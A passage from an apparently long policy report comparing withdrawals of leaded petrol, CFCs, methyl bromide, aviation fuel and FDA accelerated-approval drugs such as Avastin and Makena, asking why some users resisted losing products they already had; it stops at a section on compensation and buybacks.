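Bulb users lost very little compared with people who lose a medicine or a tool they need for work. The rule stopped them from buying more of an item that cost €0.60, and a halogen bulb gave nearly the same light. Anyone who still objected could have stockpiled incandescent bulbs. A household with 20 lamps, each needing a new bulb every two and a half years, could have bought a 30-year supply of 240 bulbs for €144 at 2009 prices, though it would also have paid for the extra electricity.

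The loss was small, yet it led to hoarding and a political dispute that lasted well over a decade. This suggests that the size of a loss is a poor guide to how strongly people will react. But the case can't show how people behave when they have no substitute or can't stockpile. Users of an online service that runs on the supplier's computers, for instance, can't store a supply of it for later.

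## How were leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals withdrawn?

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators from about 1930 and later into spray cans, foams and inhalers. Governments have since removed both chemicals from nearly all these products, with less public dispute than accompanied the end of incandescent bulbs. One likely reason is that the products worked as well as before for most people. Drivers don't care what raises the octane of their fuel if the engine runs as well and the price is about the same. The people who resisted included farmers, pilots, asthma patients and strawberry growers, who expected the replacements to work less well or cost more.

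### Why new cars needed unleaded petrol

Lead was a cheap way to raise petrol's octane, a measure of how well the fuel resists burning too early in the engine. But lead ruins catalytic converters, which remove carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Converters became mandatory on American cars from the 1975 model year, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required all but small petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974. Carmakers had to fit the new cars with fuel inlets that accepted only the nozzles on unleaded pumps.

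This was an advance limit on new cars that exempted old ones. People could keep buying leaded petrol for the cars they owned, but fewer drivers needed it as those cars were scrapped. Leaded petrol therefore lost defenders every year, unlike a pension programme, which gains them as it matures. For example, if a country has 100 million cars that can use leaded petrol and replaces 8 million of them each year with cars that need unleaded, 60 million of the old cars remain after five years and 20 million after ten.

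The EPA also limited the lead that refineries could use. The table shows the main limits for large refineries, as listed in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003).

| From | Limit |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged over leaded and unleaded petrol (0.8 in the first year for refineries that made enough extra unleaded) |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
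| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1996 | No lead additives in fuel for road vehicles |

The EPA planned to limit refineries' use of lead from 1975 but postponed this until 1979. The first limit was easier to meet than it looks, because a refinery could lower its average lead content by selling more unleaded petrol, without reducing the lead in its leaded petrol.

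Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the limits on refineries accounted for about 36 per cent of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Most of the rest came from replacing old cars. The advance limit on new cars therefore seems to have reduced lead more than the rules that took it out of existing drivers' fuel.

### How refiners came to accept the limits

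In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the lead rules that was widely expected to loosen them. Small refineries wanted relief, and makers of lead additives argued that the rules were unnecessary because lead was disappearing anyway. Instead, the EPA tightened the rules in October 1982. According to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*, many refiners that had opposed lead regulation for decades had come to oppose weakening it.

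Newell and Rogers attribute the change partly to competition. Several large refiners had already paid for equipment that raised octane without lead. Dropping the limits would have benefited rivals that had spent nothing, so these refiners preferred to keep the limits and end the exemptions for small refineries. New evidence of lead's effects on health also made it harder for the administration to weaken the limits.

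Tradable lead credits helped to settle the dispute. Under the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon, a refinery could make a million gallons at 1.3 grams if it bought credits from another that made a million gallons at 0.9. The buyer needed credits for 200,000 grams, which would have cost less than $2,000 at the usual early price of under a cent a gram. Small refineries generally found it more expensive to replace lead, and buying credits gave them more time to do it. Large refineries could earn money by selling credits.

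In 1985 the EPA also let refineries that cut lead early bank credits for use until the end of 1987. They banked credits for 10.6 billion grams of lead. Newell and Rogers estimate that banking alone saved more than $225 million. But the system attracted some 600 businesses, mainly large service stations, that earned credits by diluting leaded petrol with alcohol. Their error-filled reports slowed the EPA's checks on everyone else.

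Drivers had little reason to notice these changes. The EPA expected the limit of 0.1 grams to add $608 million to refining costs in 1986, but put the real difference in cost between leaded and unleaded petrol at less than 2 cents a gallon. It valued that year's benefits at about $1.9 billion, without counting any effect on blood pressure.

### Drivers who used the wrong fuel

Many drivers of newer cars broke the rules by filling up with leaded petrol. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) reports that, in a 1983 survey, about 15.5 per cent of the vehicles that needed unleaded fuel were running on leaded. The main reason was price, as leaded regular was about 7 cents a gallon cheaper at the pump. That gap was far larger than the difference in refining cost, because service stations used leaded regular to compete for customers. Many drivers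 also believed that engines needed lead to run well.

A driver who bought 500 gallons a year saved $35 this way, but EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) put the cost of poorer performance and extra maintenance at 19 cents a gallon, or $95 a year. Cars with damaged emission controls also produced several times as much pollution as those with working ones. Some service stations helped drivers by fitting leaded pumps with the narrow nozzles meant for unleaded fuel.

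In 1982 the EPA forecast that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988. By the time it announced the new limits, it expected 35.7 billion (EPA, 1985). Misfuelling was one cause. GAO's *EPA's Efforts to Reduce and End the Use of Lead in Gasoline* (1986), a fact sheet from Congress's audit office, adds that people were buying more petrol and keeping old cars longer than expected.

Misfuelling is some evidence against the claim that advance limits meet less resistance, because the drivers who evaded the rule had new cars. Owners of old cars could use leaded petrol legally. But evasion was easy because leaded petrol was cheaper and on sale at the next pump. The EPA hoped that the stricter limit would remove the temptation by making leaded petrol more expensive to produce. An advance limit may be harder to enforce while the older product is still on sale.

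### Why farmers delayed the ban

Owners of some older engines had reason to want leaded petrol, because lead protected the valve seats, the rings that the valves close against. Without lead, soft seats can wear down until the valves no longer seal. Hardened seats became standard on American cars around 1970, but many tractors and trucks still had soft ones.

The evidence on cars and ordinary trucks was mostly reassuring. EPA Journal describes a 1960s test in which the Ethyl Corporation ran 64 matched pairs of vehicles, with one vehicle in each pair on leaded petrol and the other on unleaded. Four of the unleaded vehicles needed new cylinder heads because their valve seats had worn, while one leaded vehicle needed a new head. But 16 of the leaded vehicles needed other valve repairs, compared with 6 of the unleaded ones. The US Army later switched 7,600 vehicles to unleaded petrol for three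 years and found only three cases of worn valve seats.

The EPA concluded that older engines needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams of lead per gallon, and set the 1986 limit at 0.1 to leave a margin. It also proposed a complete ban that could start as early as 1988. Farmers' organisations objected that nobody had tested farm machinery, which often runs at high speed under heavy load. In October 1985 the EPA agreed to study farm engines before deciding on a ban, and in December Congress required a study, as GAO reports.

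The farmers were partly right. EPA's *Report to the President and Congress on the need for leaded gasoline* found that unleaded petrol was satisfactory for low-speed engines but caused excessive wear in faster ones with soft valve seats. Fuel with a little lead was generally satisfactory, and other additives could reduce the wear. A related series of tests, *Effects of lead level on emissions and valve seat recession*, found that even 0.1 grams of lead per gallon did not prevent wear in every engine. The farmers' resistance can therefore be explained without loss aversion.

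Their objections helped to delay the ban until 1996, when it took effect under a law Congress had passed in 1990. According to Newell and Rogers, the EPA had estimated that a 1988 ban would spare about 7,000 more children from toxic levels of lead that year and prevent about 400 deaths from heart disease. But by 1988, refiners already used less than 1 per cent as much lead as in 1970, according to the EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (1996). The ban also applied only to road vehicles, so farmers, boat owners, racing drivers and pilots could keep using leaded fuel if they could find it. All but one of the refiners still making leaded petrol in 1995 had stopped by the time the ban took effect.

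Other countries phased out leaded petrol at different speeds. Algeria was the last to ban it for cars, in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*.

### Why small aircraft still use lead

The standard fuel for piston-engine aircraft, 100LL, still contains up to about 2 grams of lead per gallon. American pilots use roughly 180 million gallons of it a year, so they burn less than 400 tonnes of lead. Car petrol contained about 200,000 tons of lead in 1973, according to the EPA.

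In July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline*, which aims to end the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. The FAA is still comparing three possible replacements and expects to finish in spring 2027, according to AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*. Airports that receive federal money and sold 100LL, a leaded fuel, in 2022 must generally keep selling it until an acceptable replacement exists or the deadline arrives.

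Switching an aircraft to unleaded fuel requires at least a new fuel label, revised operating information and a logbook entry, usually from a certified mechanic, and some aircraft will also need changes to the engine. The makers of the three unleaded fuels say that pilots can mix their product with leaded 100LL, but none supports mixing it with another unleaded fuel. A pilot with a half-full tank might therefore land at an airport whose only fuel is incompatible with what is already on board. For that pilot, withdrawing the lead would also take away the ability to refuel there.

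People disagree about how serious these problems are. AOPA's *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that a replacement fuel requiring no other changes is "not feasible". Earthjustice's *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), from an environmental law group, argues that approved unleaded fuels already exist for nearly all of the roughly 175,000 aircraft concerned. Both can be right, because an approved fuel isn't necessarily sold at every airport.

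Replacing the fleet won't solve the problem soon either. Small aircraft stay in service for decades, and no rule has required new aircraft to run only on unleaded fuel, as one did for 1975 cars.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

CFCs don't burn and are not very toxic, so they seemed ideal for household use. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

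The treaty limits how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce and consume. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so it restricts new supplies but not the use of existing equipment. A family could keep its old refrigerator and have a mechanic refill it with recycled CFCs.

The limits weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. For example, a tonne of CFC-113, a solvent, counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11, which was common in foams. Countries can therefore make the cheapest cuts first within each group of chemicals.

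The 1987 agreement required richer countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Governments tightened the timetable in 1990 and again in 1992, when they also added methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill pests in soil.

| Chemical | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Freeze in 1989, 75 per cent cut in 1994, end in 1996 | Freeze in 1999, 50 per cent cut in 2005, 85 per cent cut in 2007, end in 2010 |
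| Methyl bromide | Freeze in 1995, 25 per cent cut in 1999, 50 per cent in 2001, 70 per cent in 2003, end in 2005 | Freeze in 2002, 20 per cent cut in 2005, end in 2015 |

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and related chemicals per person qualified for the later dates. They also get money from the Multilateral Fund, which richer countries pay for, to cover the extra cost of complying. For instance, if modernising a refrigerator factory costs $4 million with CFCs and $5 million without them, the fund can pay the $1 million difference. Donors agreed to provide at least $160 million for 1991–93 and $965 million for 2024–26.

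Governments can also allow limited production after a deadline for essential and critical uses. An *essential use* is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and has no feasible alternative. A *critical use* of methyl bromide is one where growers have no feasible alternative and losing the chemical would significantly disrupt the market.

Producers came to support the treaty. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, expecting to sell the replacements. Car owners faced rising prices for the CFC used in their air conditioning, partly because of an American tax introduced in 1990, and smugglers brought in cheaper supplies during the 1990s. Like misfuelling, this evasion was motivated by price and didn't require any attachment to CFCs.

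### Asthma patients and the price of inhalers

CFCs also propelled the medicine in most asthma inhalers, and governments exempted this use from the phase-out as essential. Inhalers with another propellant, a hydrofluoroalkane (HFA), went on sale in the United States in the late 1990s. The US Food and Drug Administration then banned the sale, after the end of 2008, of CFC inhalers containing albuterol, the most common medicine for sudden attacks.

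The new CFC-free inhalers contained the same medicine, but their spray felt softer and tasted different, and some patients took this to mean that it was weaker. Patients also had to clean the new inhalers more often. A campaign to save the old inhalers pointed out that medicine accounted for a tiny part of all CFC use.

Price was the more serious problem. CFC inhalers were available as cheap generics, while HFA inhalers were protected by patents. In a 2015 study of privately insured Americans, Anupam Jena and colleagues found that the average out-of-pocket payment per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.00 just after the ban, then fell to $21.00 by the end of 2010. They estimated that each extra $10 reduced the share of adults with asthma who used the inhalers by about one percentage point. They did not find an increase in hospital visits. The study left out uninsured patients, who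 had to pay the full difference themselves.

Sales of Primatene Mist, the only asthma inhaler Americans could buy without a prescription, ended on 31 December 2011 because it contained CFCs. A 2012 bill to let shops sell the remaining stock did not become law, and regulators did not approve a CFC-free version until November 2018. For almost seven years, people without a doctor could not buy a replacement inhaler over the counter.

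The makers of the patented inhalers stood to gain from the deadline that raised patients' costs. Industry support can therefore make a withdrawal easier to enact while leaving users worse off. The patients were ill and some were poor, which made it harder for them to organise.

### Growers and methyl bromide

Strawberry and tomato growers pumped methyl bromide into the soil before planting to kill weeds, worms and fungi. No single replacement worked as well against all of them on every type of soil, and a grower whose fumigant failed could lose much of a season's crop. Regulators also restricted the use of some alternatives near homes and schools because they were toxic.

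Growers in richer countries had more than a decade to prepare for the 2005 deadline, but many in the United States asked for exemptions. Their government submitted a request for each crop, technical experts reviewed it, and the treaty's members decided how much to allow. For 2005 they authorised about 9,550 tonnes for the United States, or 37 per cent of the 25,500 tonnes it had used in 1991. This was more than the general limit of 30 per cent for the previous two years, although part of the 2005 amount had to come from existing stocks.

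The exemptions then shrank. In 2016, the last year the United States had any, they covered about 235 tonnes for strawberries and cured ham, less than 1 per cent of 1991 use. Organised resistance delayed the withdrawal by more than ten years but did not stop it. The rules probably helped, because an exemption lapsed unless its users applied again and showed that no alternative was feasible. Fumigation to stop pests from crossing borders continues under a separate exemption with no end date.

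### What made the withdrawals possible?

The availability of good substitutes best explains where resistance was weak. Lead was harmful whether it came from a car or an aircraft, but American drivers got a workable alternative decades before pilots did. CFCs and methyl bromide both destroy ozone, yet growers fought for exemptions for methyl bromide, while most people who replaced a refrigerator had no reason to care which chemicals it contained. Evidence of harm therefore can't explain these differences on its own, although new findings about lead and ozone did persuade governments to bring deadlines forward. The comparison between cars and aircraft is imperfect, because aircraft emit far less lead than cars once did.

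Gradual withdrawal worked best when it gave people time to replace equipment they would have replaced anyway. It worked less well for methyl bromide, because growers had years of notice but still lacked an equally good fumigant at the deadline. Industry support also seems to have depended largely on substitutes. DuPont could sell new chemicals and large refiners had already bought new equipment, but the makers of lead additives had no comparable reason to accept withdrawal.

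Substitutes became available partly because of regulation. The rules for 1975 cars guaranteed a market for unleaded petrol, and the CFC deadlines gave companies a reason to finish developing alternatives. If governments wait for a perfect substitute before restricting a technology, companies may not invest in one.

These comparisons can't establish how much each factor mattered. Leaded petrol and CFCs are famous because their withdrawal succeeded, so they are likely to have had several advantages. A proper test would include attempts that failed despite good substitutes and supportive companies. Aviation fuel and methyl bromide help a little, because they involve similar harms and slower progress, but they also differ in the number of users and the harm a mistake can do. A driver who disliked unleaded petrol lost very little, but a pilot whose engine fails or a grower whose crop dies suffers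 most of the harm from a bad substitute, so pilots and growers have good reason to demand more proof that a substitute works.

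## What happens when regulators withdraw a drug that patients already take?

Losing a drug could be much more serious for a patient with an incurable disease than losing leaded fuel would be for American pilots, who have waited decades for a substitute. The patient may have no substitute and little time to wait for one. Some American drug approvals also come with a warning that they may not last, which makes them a good test of whether people put up less resistance to losing something they knew was provisional.

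### How accelerated approval works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally wants evidence that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better. Since 1992 it has also offered *accelerated approval* to some drugs for serious or life-threatening illnesses. To get this approval, the maker only has to show an effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement, such as tumour size on a scan, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The maker must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. The FDA may withdraw the approval if these trials fail or the maker doesn't complete them with due diligence (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*).

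Accounts from FDA officials suggest that people don't adjust their expectations to these terms. In *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023), one official says that companies agree to the condition but come to see the approval as "a vested right". Another says that by the time a trial fails, the drug has "a huge and vocal constituency" of patients who think it works and people with money at stake.

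### Avastin and breast cancer

Avastin, made by Roche's subsidiary Genentech, restricts the blood supply to tumours. The FDA approved it for bowel cancer in 2004. In February 2008 it granted accelerated approval for breast cancer that had spread, although its advisers had voted 5 to 4 against. The evidence was a trial called E2100, which measured *progression-free survival*, or how long a patient lives without the cancer getting worse.

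Two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, were meant to confirm the result. The table gives figures from *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015). Each trial compared chemotherapy plus Avastin with chemotherapy alone.

| Trial | Women enrolled | Gain in median progression-free survival | Clear gain in overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
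| E2100 | 722 | 5.5 months | No |
| AVADO | 736 | 0.9 months | No |
| RIBBON-1, taxane or anthracycline group | 622 | 1.2 months | No |
| RIBBON-1, capecitabine group | 615 | 2.9 months | No |

The first result may have been partly luck, because the researchers stopped E2100 early, after 65 per cent of the planned number of patients had got worse or died. Pazdur (2010) points out that an early estimate can be a "random high" in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*, the FDA's internal case for withdrawal. Across the trials, 37 per cent of women on Avastin had severe, life-threatening or fatal side effects, compared with 23 per cent of those on chemotherapy alone.

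The FDA's advisers voted 12 to 1 in July 2010 to remove Avastin's breast cancer approval, and in December the agency announced that it would do so. About 17,000 women with advanced breast cancer were taking the drug at the time. Genentech, which by some estimates stood to lose nearly $1 billion in sales, asked for a hearing.

The FDA received around 450 public submissions, mostly from people asking it to keep Avastin's approval. At the hearing in June 2011, 35 members of the public spoke. *Avastin Pits Breast Cancer Patients Against FDA Experts* (Salahi, 2011) reports that Priscilla Howard, who had taken the drug for more than two years, described a remarkable difference in the progression of her disease. Other women called themselves "super-responders". Christine Brunswick, a breast cancer survivor and vice president of the National Breast Cancer Coalition, was one of the few who supported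 withdrawal. She said anecdotes should not drive the decision.

The panel voted 6 to 0 to withdraw Avastin's approval. Its patient representative, Natalie Compagni-Portis, said, "I think we all wanted Avastin to succeed", but the studies "did not bear out that hope" (Associated Press, 2011). One woman accused the panel of "killing 17,000 women with one vote". FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the approval on 18 November 2011.

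### What the women lost

Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers, and doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer. But a typical 11.3-month course of treatment cost about $88,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA revokes Roche’s Avastin for breast cancer* (2011), so most women's access depended on their insurer.

Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, said it would keep paying for Avastin as a breast cancer treatment. A network of cancer centres whose guidelines many insurers follow voted 24 to 0, with one abstention, to keep recommending the drug. Blue Shield of California decided to stop paying before the FDA's final decision, and California Healthline's *Blue Shield of California To End Coverage of Avastin for Breast Cancer* names three smaller insurers that had done the same. After the approval ended, a woman's coverage for the drug could therefore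 depend on her insurer.

Many doctors had already stopped prescribing Avastin for breast cancer. Vitry and colleagues cite a study of 122 cancer practices in which this use fell by 37 per cent between May and November 2010, and by 63 per cent by the time of the FDA's final notice. Neither insurers' policies nor guidelines had changed in ways that could explain the fall. Genentech said the share of new patients receiving the drug had dropped from about 60 per cent to between 20 and 25 per cent after the July 2010 vote, according to KFF Health News' *Patients, Scientists In Different Corners For Cancer Drug Fight*. With some 29,000 new American cases a year, that would mean at least 10,000 fewer women starting Avastin annually.

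Those women seem to have attracted far less attention than the ones who feared losing a drug they were taking, even though the same trial results applied to both groups. This supports the claim that withdrawal meets more resistance, but the two groups were in different positions. Women who had stayed on Avastin for years were mostly those whose cancer had not progressed quickly, so they had personal reasons to think it worked. New patients had no experience of the drug, and their doctors were advising them to take something else.

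### Can an average hide the people a drug helps?

The super-responders' argument is that results for a whole group can hide a large benefit to a few patients. Suppose a drug lets 10 women in every 100 live two years longer and does nothing for the other 90. The average gain is only 2.4 months and the median may hardly move, so a trial could miss the benefit. But those 10 women would lose two years of life without the drug, and they would be right to object even if they had no loss aversion.

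Some patients also argued that the risk was theirs to take. A woman who expects to die within two years may accept a chance of severe bleeding for a chance to live longer. Vitry and colleagues quote cancer survivors' representatives who said that "a month can be the equivalent of a year" to someone with a short life expectancy. A group campaigning for access to experimental drugs said the decision "should be left to a woman and her doctor".

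Pazdur accepted that Avastin might help some patients, but replied that the data showed neither that such a subgroup existed nor how to identify it in advance. Testimony couldn't settle this because the women were also having chemotherapy. If Avastin had no effect, and 5 per cent of the 17,000 women would have lived unusually long on chemotherapy alone, 850 women could still sincerely credit Avastin with saving their lives. Women the drug had harmed were less likely to appear. A speaker from a survivors' group told the panel about a woman who had a brain haemorrhage, and said that "those people don't come to testify".

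The FDA answered the argument about risk by saying that patients must be able to trust an approval. Hamburg said they needed confidence that their drugs were "both safe and effective", quoted in Medical Xpress' *US revokes Roche's Avastin for breast cancer* (2011). Many people expect a lot of FDA-approved drugs. In a survey of about 3,000 American adults, which Vitry and colleagues cite, 39 per cent believed that the agency approves only "extremely effective drugs", and 25 per cent that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

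This reply is stronger against the claim that Avastin worked than against the claim that patients should decide. If people misunderstand what approval means, the agency could label provisional approvals more clearly or ask patients to acknowledge the uncertainty before they start treatment, both of which Vitry and colleagues suggest. Neither measure would help a patient who understands the risk but whose insurer refuses to pay for a drug without proven benefit.

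### Did manufacturers pay for the protest?

Manufacturers can increase resistance to a withdrawal by funding patient groups. A grant that pays for staff or for travel to a hearing can affect which patients regulators hear from, even if it doesn't change anyone's beliefs.

In the Avastin case, the best-documented payments went to experts. Nine of the 27 members of the breast cancer panel behind the cancer centres' guidelines had received financial support from Genentech. Vitry and colleagues say nobody knows whether this affected the panel's vote. They didn't trace payments to the patient groups at the hearing, so their study can't show how much of the campaign Genentech financed. Patients who believed the drug was keeping them alive had reason to protest even if nobody paid them. To separate the two motives, a researcher could compare the positions of groups that received money from a drug's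 maker with those of similar groups that did not.

### Makena and the cost of a hearing

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011 because an intermediate result seemed likely to predict clinical benefit, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Commissioner and Chief Scientist to Withdraw Approval of Makena*. A confirmatory trial later did not show that benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, held a hearing in October 2022 and withdrew the drug in April 2023, as The Hospitalist reported.

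The manufacturer, Covis (2023), stressed that Makena was the only approved treatment for these women. Asthma patients who lost their CFC inhalers, by contrast, could get the same medicine in a different inhaler. According to *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023), FDA Commissioner Robert Califf called the lack of an effective treatment "tragic", especially because preterm birth disproportionately affects Black women. But the lack of an alternative doesn't make an ineffective drug useful. Mark Hudak, a paediatrician on the advisory panel, said that keeping the drug on the market would unfairly expose vulnerable people to a treatment that didn't work (Medical Xpress, 2023).

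Women used Makena only during pregnancy, so its users changed constantly, unlike pensioners, who defend Social Security for the rest of their lives. Only the company selling it had a permanent interest in keeping it on the market.

Part of the delay came from the procedure the FDA chose. Its rules allow a quick, informal hearing for drugs with accelerated approval, but for both Avastin and Makena it kept the staff who wanted withdrawal strictly apart from the official making the decision. Hamburg said this made the Avastin decision independent and transparent. The separation also took a great deal of work, and one official remembered the whole episode as "Armageddon". Herder concludes that the agency afterwards preferred to give companies several chances to withdraw voluntarily. A drug can therefore stay on sale because the agency wants to avoid a contested hearing.

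### Lotronex came back

The FDA approved Lotronex (alosetron), a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, in February 2000. Its maker withdrew it in November because of side effects, including at least 49 cases of reduced blood flow to the bowel and 21 of serious complications from constipation, according to the FDA. Drug Topics' *FDA approves restricted marketing of alosetron* reports 137 hospitalizations, 45 major operations and four deaths. *Alosetron Hydrochloride Tablets (Lotronex — GlaxoSmithKline) Reintroduction*, by Elliott and Chan, reports at least seven deaths.

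By 18 December, the FDA had received many letters from patients, most of them about how severe the illness can be, according to *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (Woodcock, 2000). The campaign group Public Citizen argued against bringing the drug back.

In June 2002 the FDA allowed Lotronex back, but only for women with severe illness and diarrhoea who had not responded to conventional treatment. Doctors also had to enrol in a prescribing programme (FDA, 2002). BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002) reported that this was the first time the agency had let a drug return after a withdrawal for safety reasons. Victor Raczkowski, an FDA official, said that "there was a lot of pressure not to do it", but that strong demand from patients had decided the matter.

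Nine months on the market was enough to create that demand. Drug Topics describes Lotronex as the first new treatment for the condition in decades, so many patients had little else to try. A compromise was probably also possible because the FDA could describe in advance a group for whom the benefits might justify the risks, which it couldn't do for Avastin.

### How long do failed drugs stay on the market?

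By the end of 2021 the FDA had converted half of all accelerated approvals to ordinary ones, and 12 per cent had ended in withdrawal, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. Among drugs that later lost their approval, the median time to withdrawal was 10.4 years for those approved between 1992 and 2001 and 9.7 years for those approved in the following decade.

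Cancer drugs have tended to be withdrawn sooner than drugs for other diseases. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 23 withdrawn American approvals based on trials without a comparison group had lasted 5.0 years on average, with a range of 1.3 to 10.1 years. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found that only one of 57 approvals for other diseases was withdrawn for lack of evidence that the drug worked, and that approval had lasted more than 11 years.

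These figures overstate the delay that resistance causes, because much of the time was spent running trials. Avastin kept its approval for nearly four years, but only two of those came after Genentech submitted the results of its failed trials in November 2009. Makena kept its approval for about 12 years, including two and a half after the FDA proposed withdrawal.

Doctors often prescribe a drug less after a negative trial, before regulators withdraw it. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* followed 4,342 patients with five types of cancer for which drugs later lost their approval. Those drugs made up 35.5 per cent of new treatments before the negative trials were published, and still made up 15.7 per cent between publication and withdrawal.

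Most withdrawals also happen without a public fight, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how much resistance a typical withdrawal meets. Herder counts 21 withdrawn cancer approvals, and companies gave up all but Avastin's voluntarily, because of safety problems or business reasons.

### The 2022 law

In December 2022 Congress required the FDA to specify the conditions for confirmatory studies, allowed it to require that a trial be under way before it approves a drug, and gave it a shorter procedure for withdrawal. An earlier bill would have ended an approval automatically after five years unless the maker had confirmed the drug's benefit. That would have put the burden of acting on the drug's defenders, as with the expiring health insurance subsidies, but the law that passed leaves it on the FDA. Lawyers writing on JD Supra expected that manufacturers would still have ample opportunity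 to contest a withdrawal.

A failed trial doesn't automatically lead to withdrawal. In November 2025 Sarepta Therapeutics reported that Amondys 45 and Vyondys 53 had not significantly improved movement in their confirmatory trial. The company sells both drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The FDA nevertheless agreed to review Sarepta's application for full approval, which adds evidence from patients already taking the drugs, and plans to decide by 28 February 2027, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*. Existing patients can thus provide a company with new evidence for keeping a drug on the market.

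### Elevidys

Sarepta also makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease. Two patients died in March and June 2025 after liver damage linked to the treatment. The FDA paused its use in patients who could no longer walk, about half of those with the disease. In November 2025 the agency required a prominent warning about liver failure and limited the approval to patients aged four and over who could walk, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment*.

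Sarepta has since reported that, three years after treatment, patients' decline was 73 per cent slower on a test of standing up and 70 per cent slower on a ten-metre walk or run than that of patients outside the trial, who may have differed in other ways. The company is also testing whether the drug sirolimus can protect the livers of about 25 patients who can't walk. According to Sarepta (2026), dosing had begun by April 2026, and the company planned to release results by the end of the year. Meanwhile, sales of Elevidys fell, and in July 2026 the company named a new chief executive (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

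Patients receive Elevidys only once, so the restriction did not interrupt anyone's ongoing treatment. It affected patients who were still waiting. For them it worked like a limit set before a drug comes into use, though some families had probably been counting on treatment.

### Fighting for a drug that nobody can buy yet

The history of accelerated approval suggests that refusing a new drug can be politically hard, so people may not resist mainly the loss of things they already have. The FDA created accelerated approval under intense pressure from AIDS patients and activists who wanted faster access to new treatments. One long-serving official told Herder that they were "very militant" in the early 1990s and, when no drugs existed, were willing to take anything. They became more selective once they had some treatments to compare.

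Eteplirsen, another of Sarepta's Duchenne drugs, provoked a similar campaign. The main study had only 12 patients. Eight received the drug and four a placebo for 24 weeks, and then all 12 took the drug. The chief evidence was an increase in dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. The FDA had previously rejected a different Duchenne drug after three randomised trials with 290 patients.

More than a thousand people attended the FDA's advisory meeting on eteplirsen in April 2016, many of them families asking for approval. A split committee voted against approval, and the FDA's reviewers also opposed it, according to Asianet Newsable's *SRPT Stock Climbs After Sarepta Seeks Permanent FDA Nod*. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them, partly because she feared that without an approval the drug's maker, Sarepta, would fail and nobody would find out whether eteplirsen worked.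 The FDA granted accelerated approval in September, and nearly ten years later Sarepta had still not applied for full approval.

The same happened with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. After advisers questioned its effectiveness in November 2020, patient groups met the FDA's leaders. An official said afterwards that patients were "willing to accept some uncertainty". The agency approved the drug the following June. Neither case proves that campaigners changed the decision, since Woodcock and others had their own reasons for approval. But these patients got the decisions they wanted on drugs that were not yet on sale, while the women defending Avastin failed to get the decision they wanted on a drug already in use.

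Unlike most people who might want a new product, people with a serious disease know from their diagnosis that they need it, and patient groups help them find one another. Their health may also get worse while they wait. An untreated boy with Duchenne will probably lose the ability to walk, so refusing him a drug that might work can feel like taking something away. Loss aversion could therefore also make people fight a limit set before a product becomes available.

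These campaigns are famous because they were unusually large, so we can't use them to estimate how often patients fight for unapproved drugs. But they show that restricting a product before it reaches the market can also provoke strong opposition. The people most likely to oppose such a restriction are those who already know what they need and have no other way to get it, and few buyers of an ordinary new product are in that position.

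## Can compensation and buybacks reduce resistance?

The women who lost Avastin received no payment from the FDA, and money would have been a poor replacement for a drug they believed was keeping them alive. Owners of firearms and cars are easier to compensate because those goods have a market price, but many owners will be dissatisfied if the government pays them that price.

### Why the market price is too low for some owners

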